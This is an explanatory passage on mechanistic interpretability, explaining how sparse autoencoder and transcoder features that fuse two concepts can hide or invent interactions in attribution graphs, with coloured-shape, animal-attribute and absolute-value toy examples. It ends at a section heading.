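# How features that fuse two concepts misstate the steps in sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs

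## How circuit diagrams are drawn from learned features, and what a fused node is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain, step by step, how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Much of this work on language models produces circuit diagrams. Each node in a diagram stands for something represented in the model's internal activity as it processes a text, such as a noun being plural or the topic being basketball. The edges show how strongly each node affects later nodes and the model's prediction of the next word. Researchers train a second network to break the model's activity into pieces, and the pieces that are active on a given text become the nodes, so nobody has to pick them by hand.

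A piece of a circuit diagram does not necessarily represent a single concept. If it represents two, the diagram can omit the step where the model combines them or show a combination that the model never makes. Both errors come from how researchers build the diagrams.

### The residual stream and the MLP layers

A transformer, the neural network behind nearly all language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to a running total at each position in the text, which researchers call the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work within a position. They multiply the vector by one matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers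 (the neurons), and multiply by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

Neurons make poor nodes for a circuit diagram because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Researchers therefore look for these directions and treat neurons as mixtures of them.

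### Dictionaries of features

The standard tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few active features. Take the activation vector h at some chosen place in the model. The SAE computes

z = f(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + c

where E is the encoder matrix, D the decoder matrix, b and c are constants, and f sets low values to zero. The list z is much longer than h, often 32 times longer or more according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for drawing these diagrams. Each entry of z is a feature. Its row in E determines what it responds to, and its column in D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

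‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) measures how much of the dictionary is active, and λ sets how heavily that activity is penalized. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of z. Either way, the designer trades accuracy against sparsity, which is usually measured by L0, the average number of features active per token.

The training loss doesn't refer to concepts. A concept is a property that a person would name, such as "plural", while a feature is whatever unit training produces. Researchers label each feature afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes. Many papers call these units "latents" instead, and Shi and colleagues do so deliberately because it still has to be established whether the units match anything in the model.

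An SAE describes what is in the vector at one place, which makes it awkward for tracing a computation. A signal from one layer's features must pass through an MLP to reach the next layer's features, and because the MLP is nonlinear, the strength of that link depends on everything else in the input. Transcoders avoid this problem by standing in for the MLP. A transcoder uses the same two equations as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

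A per-layer transcoder (PLT) predicts the output of its own layer only. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the reconstruction at layer ℓ is a sum over the features of every layer up to ℓ. In *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that set out the current method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs on a loss that adds the squared error, summed over layers, to a penalty of λ·tanh(c·‖d‖·a) for each feature, where a is the feature's activation, d its decoder vector and c a constant. Since tanh levels off, the penalty is hardly larger for a strongly active feature than for a moderately active one, so it behaves roughly like a count of active features.

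Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

CLTs produce shorter diagrams than PLTs. With PLTs, a concept that persists through the model tends to appear once per layer. On one analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a seven-step chain of features that were all about Copenhagen, whereas the CLT put all of it into features at layer 1. But they acknowledge that the CLT's causal structure differs from the model's. On this prompt, the PLT graph had Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph cannot show.

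### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of one prompt's computation, and its edges show each feature's linear contribution to later features and to the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes in full how to build these graphs for the open Qwen-3 models.

To build an attribution graph, researchers first replace every MLP layer in the model with its transcoder, which gives them the replacement model. Run on its own, this model approximates the original only roughly. With the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder (CLT), its top next token matched the original's on 50% of a set of test prompts, from which Ameisen and colleagues had removed the easy ones. That is too inaccurate to explain what the original did on a particular prompt, so researchers fix the prompt and add an error node at every layer and position, equal to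 the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt.

The match is exact by construction, so it is not evidence about the steps in between. A transcoder could compute the right output through different steps, and the sums would still match. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely a replacement follows the original model's steps, beyond producing the same outputs. They test this separately by perturbing features and comparing the effects.

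The attention pattern and normalisation are the two remaining nonlinear parts of the model outside the MLPs. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position takes from each other position, and normalisation rescales the vector before each layer. Researchers freeze both at the values they had on the prompt, so the steps between one feature and the next involve only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.

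The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is then

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the virtual weight. In the simplest case, where two PLT features are at the same position and no attention is involved, the virtual weight is the inner product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. It measures how closely the direction s adds matches the direction t responds to. For a CLT feature, the source's vector is the sum of its decoder vectors for all the layers between source and target. Attention layers add terms in which the frozen attention weights carry the source's vector to another position. Token embeddings and error nodes have the same kind of edges, though error nodes have no incoming ones.

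The edges coming into a feature add up to the feature's value before its threshold is applied. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, the threshold function is JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it is above the threshold and otherwise returns zero. These thresholds are the only nonlinearities left in the local replacement model, so everything non-additive happens inside the nodes rather than between them.

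Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 1 and two sources contribute 0.7 each. Either source alone leaves the target at zero, while the two together bring it to 1.4. This is an interaction, meaning that the joint effect of two concepts differs from the sum of their separate effects. If the threshold were 0.5 instead, either source alone would activate the target. But on a prompt where both sources are active, the graph would look the same in both cases, with two edges of 0.7 into a node at 1.4, so the edges do not show whether activating the target takes both sources or just one. Shi and colleagues make a related point that the formula assumes the target is active, and so does not establish that a given source activated it.

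The full graph can have up to millions of edges for even a short prompt, which is far too many to look at, so researchers prune it by influence. They take the absolute values of the edges, rescale them so that each node's inputs sum to one, and add up the strength of every path from a node to the output. They then keep the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the influence, and the smallest set of edges that accounts for 98% of what is left. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but about one in 500 edges. Pruning can also lower completeness, a score for how much of the important nodes' input comes from features rather than errors. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that completeness fell from 0.87 in a lightly pruned graph of 236 nodes to 0.70 in the default graph of 55. The pruned graph is usually still too detailed, so researchers merge features that play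 the same role on the prompt into a single box called a supernode.

Errors also make up a large part of the unpruned graphs. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence from input to output passes through features without passing through an error node. For the 18-layer model, it was 0.37 with PLTs and 0.61 with CLTs. Training methods are still improving. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) changes how a CLT divides its active features among layers and reports a replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a per-layer allocation at the same 360 features per token.

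The sparse feature circuit, an older kind of diagram, has SAE features as nodes, selected by their estimated causal effect on a behaviour. Because the MLPs stay in place, the method estimates these effects with gradient approximations, which Hanna and colleagues describe as fast but of lower quality than direct ablation. Transcoder graphs have exact edges, but only for the local replacement model.

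### What frozen attention leaves out

In one example, Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG" when the N is already given. The graph has three main paths, one from each of the remaining words, through features such as "say _A" to a feature for "say DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. They guess that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends, an effect the method leaves out.

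In other cases the graph omits the main part of the computation. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that token rather than another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) add this information by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. To do this, they switch from transcoders to SAEs on the residual stream, so the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear.

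This gap is separate from the problem of fused nodes. Even if a graph fully explained why attention moved information from one position to another, a single node in it could still stand for two concepts.

### Fused nodes and why sparsity favours them

A fused node is a single node in a circuit diagram whose feature is active when two or more concepts occur together. Factored features instead represent each concept separately, so several are active at once.

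Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give a likely example of a fused feature from a real dictionary. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Applied to all 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, the method explained about 55% of their variance with around four components per feature. This evidence is only suggestive, because the second SAE analyzes the dictionary's weights and not the language model itself.

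*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) gives an early argument for why training should produce fused features. Suppose a model has three concepts and the SAE has room for three features. Concepts 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while concept 3 is rare. With factored features, one per concept, two features are active whenever concepts 1 and 2 occur together. The SAE can reduce the number of active features by learning one feature for "1 without 2", one for "2 without 1" and one for "both". The first two need negative encoder weights so that each stays off when the other concept is present. Otherwise, all three would fire when both concepts are present, and sparsity would not improve. Concept 3 no longer has its own feature and is reconstructed less accurately, but the total loss is still lower if concept 3 is rare enough and the sparsity weight λ is high enough.

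When the penalty counts active features, k separate features add λk to the loss, while one merged feature adds λ plus any reconstruction error it leaves. Merging therefore lowers the loss when λ(k − 1) exceeds that error. If the concepts always occur together in the same proportions, a merged feature leaves no error, so any positive λ favors merging. *HiPACE* (2026) works out a threshold of this kind for a particular family of synthetic data.

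Widening the dictionary seems to strengthen the incentive to fuse concepts, even when there is room for every concept separately. Till expected the extra room to go to further combinations, such as the same two concepts in different proportions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that with unlimited width and a penalty on the sum of activations, a dictionary with one feature per data point is optimal. If two features with different directions are active on one data point, a single feature aligned with that data point reconstructs it just as well with less total activation, just as the direct line between two places is shorter than a route with a corner in it.

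Features can also fuse without the penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) considers an SAE with no penalty and two features, only one of which may be active at a time. When two concepts occur together, a feature for the first alone misses the second completely, while a feature that mixes them equally reconstructs the input perfectly. So if the designer sets L0 below the number of active concepts, the reconstruction term itself favours mixing.

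These arguments concern which dictionary has the lowest loss, and training may not find it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with nested concepts. Theory for the two-concept case predicts merging, but none of the SAEs merged concepts, and none fully recovered the true ones. Every run settled on a spread-out code about ten times denser than the true one. By contrast, a March 2024 follow-up to Till's post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, reports that SAEs do learn composed features in such models. The incentive to fuse looks solid to the extent that the mathematics applies, but one has to check whether a given dictionary has fused a given pair of concepts.

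Fusion is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, feature splitting and feature absorption. A polysemantic feature is active when any one of several unrelated concepts occurs, whereas a fused node is active when its concepts occur together. Feature splitting occurs when a wider dictionary replaces one general feature ("maths") with several narrower ones ("topology", "geometry"). In feature absorption, the subject of *A is for Absorption* (2024), a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature has taken over. For example, a feature for words that start with S does not activate on "short", because a feature for "short" carries the S information there. *Tree SAE* (2026) lists fusion alongside splitting and absorption under the name "feature composition", and gives the example of a "red triangle" feature in place of separate "red" and "triangle" features.

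Splitting and fusion overlap. Anthropic researchers found separate features for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing, and took them for finer units of the model. Till reads them as combinations of "the" with a topic, in which case "splitting" and "fusion" describe the same thing.

### Hidden and false interactions

A fused node can be accurate. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may itself merge concepts that tend to occur together, in which case a dictionary that also merges them describes the model correctly. The node is wrong when it combines concepts that the model represents separately.

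Till's pair could appear in a diagram as one node, "'the' in mathematical prose", with an edge to the output "theorem". The model itself might represent "the" and "mathematical prose" as separate directions, with a later layer that raises "theorem" only when both are present. That AND would be a hidden interaction, because the diagram shows only a single node passing a signal on.

In another possible model, "the" slightly raises the scores of all nouns, "mathematical prose" slightly raises the scores of all mathematical words, and "theorem" scores highest because the two contributions add up. This model handles the two concepts independently, but the fused node is active only when both are present, so the diagram shows an interaction that doesn't exist in the model.

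Both cases appear in the graph as one box and one arrow, but the errors run in opposite directions. Determining which error has occurred, if either has, requires knowing the model's own steps, and inspecting the graph more carefully won't reveal them. Researchers know these steps in full only for small networks that they built or solved themselves. For language models, they have to infer the steps from interventions and from comparisons between dictionaries.

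## How a fused node changes a diagram of coloured shapes

Two colours and two shapes are enough to produce both errors. Suppose a model represents four objects at some layer: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Later units respond to the colour, the shape or a combination of the two. A researcher diagramming this could draw "red" and "square" as separate nodes or "red square" as one node, depending on which features the dictionary has learned.

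Thorpe devised the coloured shapes in 1989 to discuss codes in neuroscience. Olah (2023) borrowed them for *Distributed Representations*, an informal note on how networks store combinations of concepts. SAE researchers usually talk about a "red triangle". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists the "red triangle" feature among the known failures of SAEs and credits it to a 2024 paper by Wattenberg and Viégas. Researchers also use "red triangle" for the argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, although its examples are words in mathematical prose.

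### Why the fused dictionary is sparser

Let r, b, s and c be the model's directions for red, blue, square and circle, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The model represents a red square as r + s, a red circle as r + c, and so on.

An SAE with four features can reconstruct these vectors perfectly in two ways. The factored dictionary has one feature for each of r, b, s and c, and every object activates two of them at strength 1. The fused dictionary has one feature per object. Decoder vectors normally have length 1, so the "red square" feature has the decoder vector (r + s)/√2 and activates at strength √2.

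Both dictionaries have four features and no reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term. If the penalty counts active features, it is 1 per object for the fused dictionary and 2 for the factored one. If it adds up activations, it is √2 (about 1.41) and 2. The fused dictionary has the lower loss for any λ above zero, so lowering λ doesn't help.

The saving requires each fused feature to stay off for the other three objects. The inner product of the "red square" encoder direction is 1.41 with a red square and 0.71 with a red circle or a blue square, so the encoder needs a threshold between those values. With that threshold, the encoder computes "red AND square", which is ReLU(red + square − 1) up to a scale factor, where "red" and "square" are 1 or 0 and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

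*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports an experiment that trained SAEs on this kind of data. The toy network had to store two pairs of mutually exclusive concepts in two dimensions. It put opposites in opposite directions, as if red pointed right, blue left, square up and circle down. SAEs trained on its activations mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations such as red square. The researchers varied the learning rate and the penalty weight a hundredfold each, and only one setting gave a run that mostly recovered the separate concepts.

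They then let the strengths of the two concepts vary independently, and were surprised that the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. The penalty explains at least part of this. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the separate features have an average total activation of 1, while the diagonal features have an average of √2 × 2/3, or about 0.94, so the pairs still incur a slightly smaller penalty.

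When three quarters of the inputs contained only one concept, the SAEs found the separate concepts more often, but not reliably. The same arithmetic now clearly favours the separate features (0.63 against 0.77), so these failures probably come from training getting stuck rather than from the objective.

One reader of the post questioned whether this was a failure, since the activations contain no trace of the axes the researchers had in mind. A different network that stored four pairs could have produced the same data. The objection seems right, within limits, because an SAE is trained only on the activations at one layer, and these don't show whether the model uses colour and shape separately or as pairs.

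Transcoders can have the same problem. Suppose an MLP rotates the vectors and does nothing that depends on colour and shape together. Its output is then four rotated objects, and a transcoder can predict each one with a single active feature such as "red square", just as an SAE can.

### When separate concepts are the sparser code

Two colours and two shapes are a special case because they form four pairs, the same as the number of concepts. With five colours and three shapes, as in Olah's note, a dictionary of pairs needs 15 features and a factored one needs 8. Each pair also becomes rarer as the number of concepts grows, so giving it its own feature is less worthwhile.

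The factored dictionary can also have fewer active features than the dictionary of pairs when several concepts of each kind are active at once. With two families of nine concepts and three active in each, the dictionary of pairs has 81 features, of which 3 × 3 = 9 are active, while the factored dictionary has 18, of which 3 + 3 = 6 are active. A well-tuned SAE should therefore learn the factored set. In general, when k concepts are active in each family, the dictionary of pairs has k² active features and the factored dictionary has 2k, so the pairs use fewer when k is one, the same number when k is two, and more when k is three or higher.

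The count of nine holds if every pair feature activates whenever both its concepts are present. Three pair features that share no concepts would reconstruct the same input with fewer active features than either dictionary uses, but there is no obvious way for a single thresholded encoder to activate only those three and keep the other six off.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a more general result in favour of separate features. They assume that a model builds every activation from at most K of M basic features, and that one can recover those features from the activation. If the inputs cover every combination of K features at sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer than M features needs at least 2K active on some inputs.

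Their illustration is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". This problem does not arise with coloured shapes, because every colour comes with a shape and nothing is both red and blue. The condition of the theorem therefore fails, and the fused dictionary can use one active feature where the factored one needs two.

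A fused feature fits the model's activations less well when a concept varies in strength. If the model represents a pale red square as 0.4r + s, the closest approximation using the "red square" feature is 0.7r + 0.7s, which leaves a squared error of 0.18. With a penalty of λ per active feature, fusing still gives a lower loss on that input if λ is above 0.18. Peng and colleagues note that no dictionary can separate two concepts that always occur together in the training data.

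They also looked for merged features in SAEs trained on text embeddings from Google's Gemini embedding model, using the features of their largest SAE (131,072 features) as stand-ins for the basic ones. In an SAE with 2,048 features, the feature for the prefix "ab" was a mixture of "ab" (weight 0.85) and the more general "a" (0.36). The feature for "a" was active on only 24% of the "ab" cases. The general feature recovered when the smaller SAEs were allowed more active features, so tight sparsity seems to be at least partly responsible. *Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, which would make this problem common.

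However, about 70% of the directions in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE they trained, which suggests that fusing is far from universal. All of this evidence is indirect because a larger SAE is not ground truth about the model, and an embedding model does not predict text.

The sparser dictionary may also be the wrong one. A model could use all 81 pairs in the example above because they make later steps easier. Olah gives a reason it might. If a layer stores each (colour, shape) pair separately, a later unit can use a weighted sum to pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. If the layer stores colours and shapes separately, no weighted sum can do this. The two wanted objects contain black, white, circle and triangle once each, and so do the two unwanted ones, so the combined score of the wanted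 objects always equals that of the unwanted ones.

Training a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects "red" in the activations, doesn't settle the matter either. Olah points out that the probe would succeed on the layer of pairs, which has no "red" feature, because it could add up all the red pairs.

### Two units drawn with each dictionary

Now suppose the model does store colour and shape separately, and two later units use them. Unit A computes 2 × red. Unit B computes ReLU(red + square − 1). A responds to red objects of any shape, while B responds only to red squares.

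On a prompt with a red square, the fused feature's edge into unit A is its activation times its virtual weight, √2 × 2/√2 = 2. The 1 that B subtracts isn't an edge, because it acts as B's threshold.

| Unit | Edges with factored features | Edge with fused features | Value of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2 × red | red: 2, square: 0 | red square: 2 | 2 |
| B = ReLU(red + square − 1) | red: 1, square: 1 | red square: 2 | 1 |

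For unit A, the fused edge has the right size but does not show whether being square mattered. A unit that computed 2 × square, or red + square, would also have a single edge of 2 from "red square". Someone who reads the label literally will probably infer a false interaction, that A detects red squares.

The fused graph hides the interaction at unit B. The two edges that met at B have become one, so B appears to relay a "red square" signal that already existed. The replacement model still computes the AND, but it does so one step too early, in the encoder of the "red square" feature. The researchers trained that encoder, and the model itself has no such earlier step.

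The factored graph of B is better but still incomplete, because two converging edges don't show whether a unit needs both inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that an attribution graph alone isn't enough to compute a model's output, because it omits the functions that connect its nodes.

With factored features, a researcher can learn more by switching off one node at a time. Without "square", A stays at 2 and B falls to 0. Without "red", both fall to 0. In the fused graph, switching off the single node removes red and square together. A falls from 2 to 0 and B falls from 1 to 0, so the researcher cannot tell from this experiment which unit ignores shape and which requires it.

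### The interaction contrast

Statistics has a standard measure of whether two factors interact. Let f(1,1) be a unit's value when both concepts are present, f(1,0) and f(0,1) its values when only one is, and f(0,0) its value when neither is. The interaction contrast is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

In epidemiology, *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives this formula for the risk of disease under two risk factors. The contrast is the effect of the first factor when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. If the contrast is zero, the combined effect of the two factors is the sum of their separate effects.

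In the coloured-shapes example, the first number stands for red (1) or blue (0) and the second for square (1) or circle (0). The contrast is 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0 for unit A and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for unit B. Any unit that takes a weighted sum of separate colour and shape directions has a contrast of zero, whatever its weights.

The answer depends on the scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, which covers trials that test two treatments at once, defines interaction separately for differences in response rates and for ratios of them. In a language model, the choice is usually between logits and probabilities. Suppose a token has a logit of −2 relative to everything else, and "red" and "square" each add 1. On logits, the contrast is zero. The probabilities are 12% with neither concept, 27% with either one and 50% with both, which gives a contrast of about 8 percentage points.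 Those points come from converting logits into probabilities, and the model has no step that combines red with square. For a claim about a particular unit, it makes sense to use the value that the unit computes.

Calculating the contrast takes four measurements, and a graph of one prompt provides only one. Researchers can make the same four-way comparison in a language model by editing prompts or features, but they have to decide what counts as removing a concept.

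### Adding up the edges from fused features

Some researchers think fused features do little harm here. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so their combined edges to later units should contain the same information as an edge from "red". On this view, the fused dictionary describes the model's activity differently but equally well, and it may even be meaningless to ask whether the model "really" uses "red square" or "red" and "square", since it doesn't use human concepts.

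One can check the claim about edges by drawing four fused graphs, one per object. The edges into B are the ones before its threshold.

| Object | Edge into A | Value of A | Edge into B | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The objection holds for unit A. Changing blue to red raises the edge by 2 for both shapes, and changing the shape leaves the edge the same, so the four graphs together show that A depends only on colour. More generally, if a unit takes a weighted sum, subtracting the "blue square" edge from the "red square" edge cancels the shape's contribution and leaves the red weight minus the blue weight.

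Averaging the red edges can give the wrong value for the edge from "red". For a unit that computes red + square, the two red edges are 2 and 1, which average 1.5, but the true edge from "red" is 1. Subtracting the blue edge from the red edge for each shape gives the correct value of 1 in both cases.

None of this is possible with a single graph. On a red-square prompt, the "red circle" feature has an activation of zero, so it has no edge to add or subtract. The defence therefore applies to a collection of graphs, or to a table of the weights behind them, but not to the diagram a reader usually sees.

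For unit B the method fails even with all four graphs. Its edges are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the same as those of a unit that adds red and square with no threshold. The interaction contrast of the edges is zero, while the contrast of B's values is 1. Changing blue to red raises B by 1 if the object is a square and by 0 if it is a circle, so no single edge from "red" could be the right size for both shapes. In practice the edges of 1 wouldn't appear in the graphs, because B is inactive on those prompts and attribution graphs leave out inactive targets. A researcher would have to look up the weights and apply B's threshold to them.

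A more modest defence is that it's useful to know that a model represents redness and squareness, even if the dictionary divides them up differently from the model. That seems fair for someone who wants to know what information a layer contains. The defence mostly fails for circuit diagrams, because researchers wanted the dictionary to find the model's own units. Raw neurons also contain all the information, with no reconstruction error, and one could in principle recover those units from them by studying what later layers do.

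### Animals, attributes and circuits that need both

The model discussed so far has one correct set of units, and the only problem is finding it. A thought experiment about animals suggests that a single layer may not have one correct set.

Suppose a model has directions for 1,000 animals, all lying in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activation space. Directions for 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length, span the same subspace. The "elephant" direction is then a weighted sum of the attribute directions, with weights typically around 1/√50, or 0.14.

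Some of the model's circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read attributes. For example, one circuit connects a furry animal in the room with trouble for people with allergies. The size direction might also represent the size of houses and economies.

If a researcher uses the animals as nodes, the fact-lookup circuits look simple, but a circuit that uses size has a small connection to each of 1,000 animals. Only a few animals are active on any one prompt, so each graph may look tidy even though the graphs make little sense together. If the researcher uses the attributes as nodes instead, the allergy circuit looks simple, but a circuit that responds to "cat" together with "space" needs 50 edges for the cat alone.

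Putting both the animal and attribute directions in one dictionary doesn't solve the problem. Each weighted set already adds up to the whole activation vector, so including both at full strength gives a vector twice as long as the real one. Halving every activation corrects the length but makes the graph wrong. A circuit that reads only "elephant" would appear to get half its input from the elephant node and half from the 50 attributes, and a circuit that reads only "size" would appear to get half its input from animals.

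In such a model, whether "elephant" is a fused node depends on which circuit uses it. It is the right unit for looking up facts about elephants, but in the allergy circuit it obscures the one attribute that matters. The coloured-shapes example has the same structure if one unit responds to colour and another stores a fact about red squares, but there a poor choice of nodes adds one edge instead of 50 or 1,000.

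Researchers who discussed the example disagreed about whether "elephant" is a unit in this model. Critics saw it as a combination of attributes, like "red triangle". If the direction is only a sum of attributes, the model can't represent an elephant with an arbitrary set of attributes, or tell an elephant from a rabbit that has the same ones. The attributes can vary freely, so they, rather than "elephant", should be the nodes. An "elephant" unit would need a direction that remains when all the attributes are removed.

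The reply was that the direction is special because later circuits read it. One can describe everything in the model as a combination of attributes or of neurons, but either description would make it very hard to recognise the circuits that look up facts about elephants. The model can also store "elephant" and "tiny" together, with some interference because the elephant direction already includes a value for size.

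One critic imagined fine-tuning the model on which animals' names score well in Scrabble. The new circuits might read the old attributes plus a Scrabble attribute, while the old circuit for "elephants are afraid of mice" kept reading the old combination. A tool that labelled both inputs "elephant" would treat two different directions as one. The proponent agreed that such a tool would be bad, but argued that directions can drift during fine-tuning in any model. Many circuits would still look messy in any single dictionary even if animals were more than their attributes, for example if the model had 50 more dimensions in which each animal had an arbitrary direction of its own.

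The reply seems stronger on the narrow question of drawing circuits, because a diagram has to show which direction each unit reads, whether or not that direction is a basic concept. A thought experiment can't settle how often language models are built this way.

One way around the problem is to decompose the model's weights, which determine the directions that each circuit reads. In the coloured-shapes network, the input weights are 2r for unit A and r + s for unit B, whichever dictionary is trained on the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues have applied this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. Training favours a split in which only a few pieces matter on any input and removing any combination of the others does not change the output much, even when the combination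 is chosen to do the most damage.

The pieces always add up to the original weights, so nothing replaces the model's own layers. In principle, one piece could respond to "elephant" and another to "size" without counting anything twice. But the decomposition withstood only weak attacks. A 20-step search for a damaging combination changed the output moderately, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.83, and a 320-step search changed it drastically, with a KL divergence of 40.2. The paper's circuit diagrams are also still attribution graphs, so an AND and a sum can look the same even when the nodes are the right pieces.

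## A network that computes absolute values and a transcoder that memorises one input

The coloured shapes show how a fused feature would change a diagram, but not whether training a transcoder produces one. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on an even simpler network with no hidden steps, and the transcoders learned a combination that the network never makes. Olah asks readers to treat the informal note like early results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and to hold all its claims with low confidence.

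The experiment addresses mechanistic faithfulness, a concern that applies to transcoders rather than SAEs. Any set of understandable features that adds up to a layer's activations is a valid description of what they contain, but a transcoder also has to use the right steps. Replacing only one layer with each transcoder gives some protection. Different sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list, but if two of them had to match in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. The experiment shows that a transcoder can still use the wrong steps within a single layer.

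### The repeated input

The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

The first term handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones. Nothing connects one coordinate to another. In the training data, each coordinate is a random number between −1 and 1 with some fixed probability, and otherwise zero.

Transcoders trained on this data recover the network's neurons almost exactly, with one feature for each ReLU(x_i) and one for each ReLU(−x_i). This depends partly on the penalty. Transcoders with an ordinary penalty on the sum of activations learned duplicate features, so Olah used a tanh penalty like the one in *Circuit Tracing*.

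Olah then replaced a fraction of the training inputs with one fixed input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...). The network treats p like any other input and returns p, since the absolute value of 1 is 1. The transcoder, however, learned a feature of the form

p × ReLU(w(p·x) − b)

where p·x is the sum of the first three coordinates, w is a positive weight and b sets the threshold. This feature detects p and outputs p. Olah calls it a datapoint feature.

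The note examines in detail a run with 5% repetition, chosen so that memorisation would be marginal. The transcoder learned the datapoint feature and kept the features for the first three coordinates in a rotated form that doesn't activate on p. For example, a feature could read x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2 instead of x₁. It would still equal 1 when only the first coordinate is 1, but would equal 0 on p. The "1 without 2" features in Till's argument have negative encoder weights for the same reason.

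### When a datapoint feature forms

If the network itself has not memorised p, a datapoint feature forms only if the transcoder's training data repeats p and training penalises active features. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determines whether the feature forms.

Counting active features, as we would for any fused feature, gives the same answer. Memorising p replaces three active features with one, so if p makes up a fraction r of the data, the sparsity penalty falls by 2λr per input on average. But the rotated features cause error on other inputs, and this error hardly depends on λ or on r when r is small. Memorising p therefore lowers the total loss once λr is large enough.

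To measure memorisation, Olah took each feature's contribution to the output on p, which is its activation times its decoder vector. The feature's score is the length of that contribution along p minus its largest coordinate, with negative results set to zero. A feature that outputs only the first coordinate contributes (1, 0, 0), and 0.58 − 1 is negative, so it scores 0. A feature that outputs all of p scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. The transcoder's total is the sum of its features' scores. Olah calls the measure crude, but it separates the two solutions in this network.

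Datapoint features are not always errors, because a network can itself memorise training examples. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for small networks that had done this. The networks had to compress inputs with 10,000 coordinates into two dimensions. When trained on few examples, they represented each example with its own direction, and when trained on many, they represented five of the coordinates and mostly ignored the rest. In a follow-up experiment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, and the network represented that example in place of one of the five coordinates.

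A transcoder for Jermyn's network should have a datapoint feature, because the network itself has one. In the absolute-value experiment, only the transcoder memorised an input. The feature could look the same in both cases, so finding one in a language model's transcoder doesn't show whether the model memorised the input or only the transcoder did.

### How the feature ties three coordinates together

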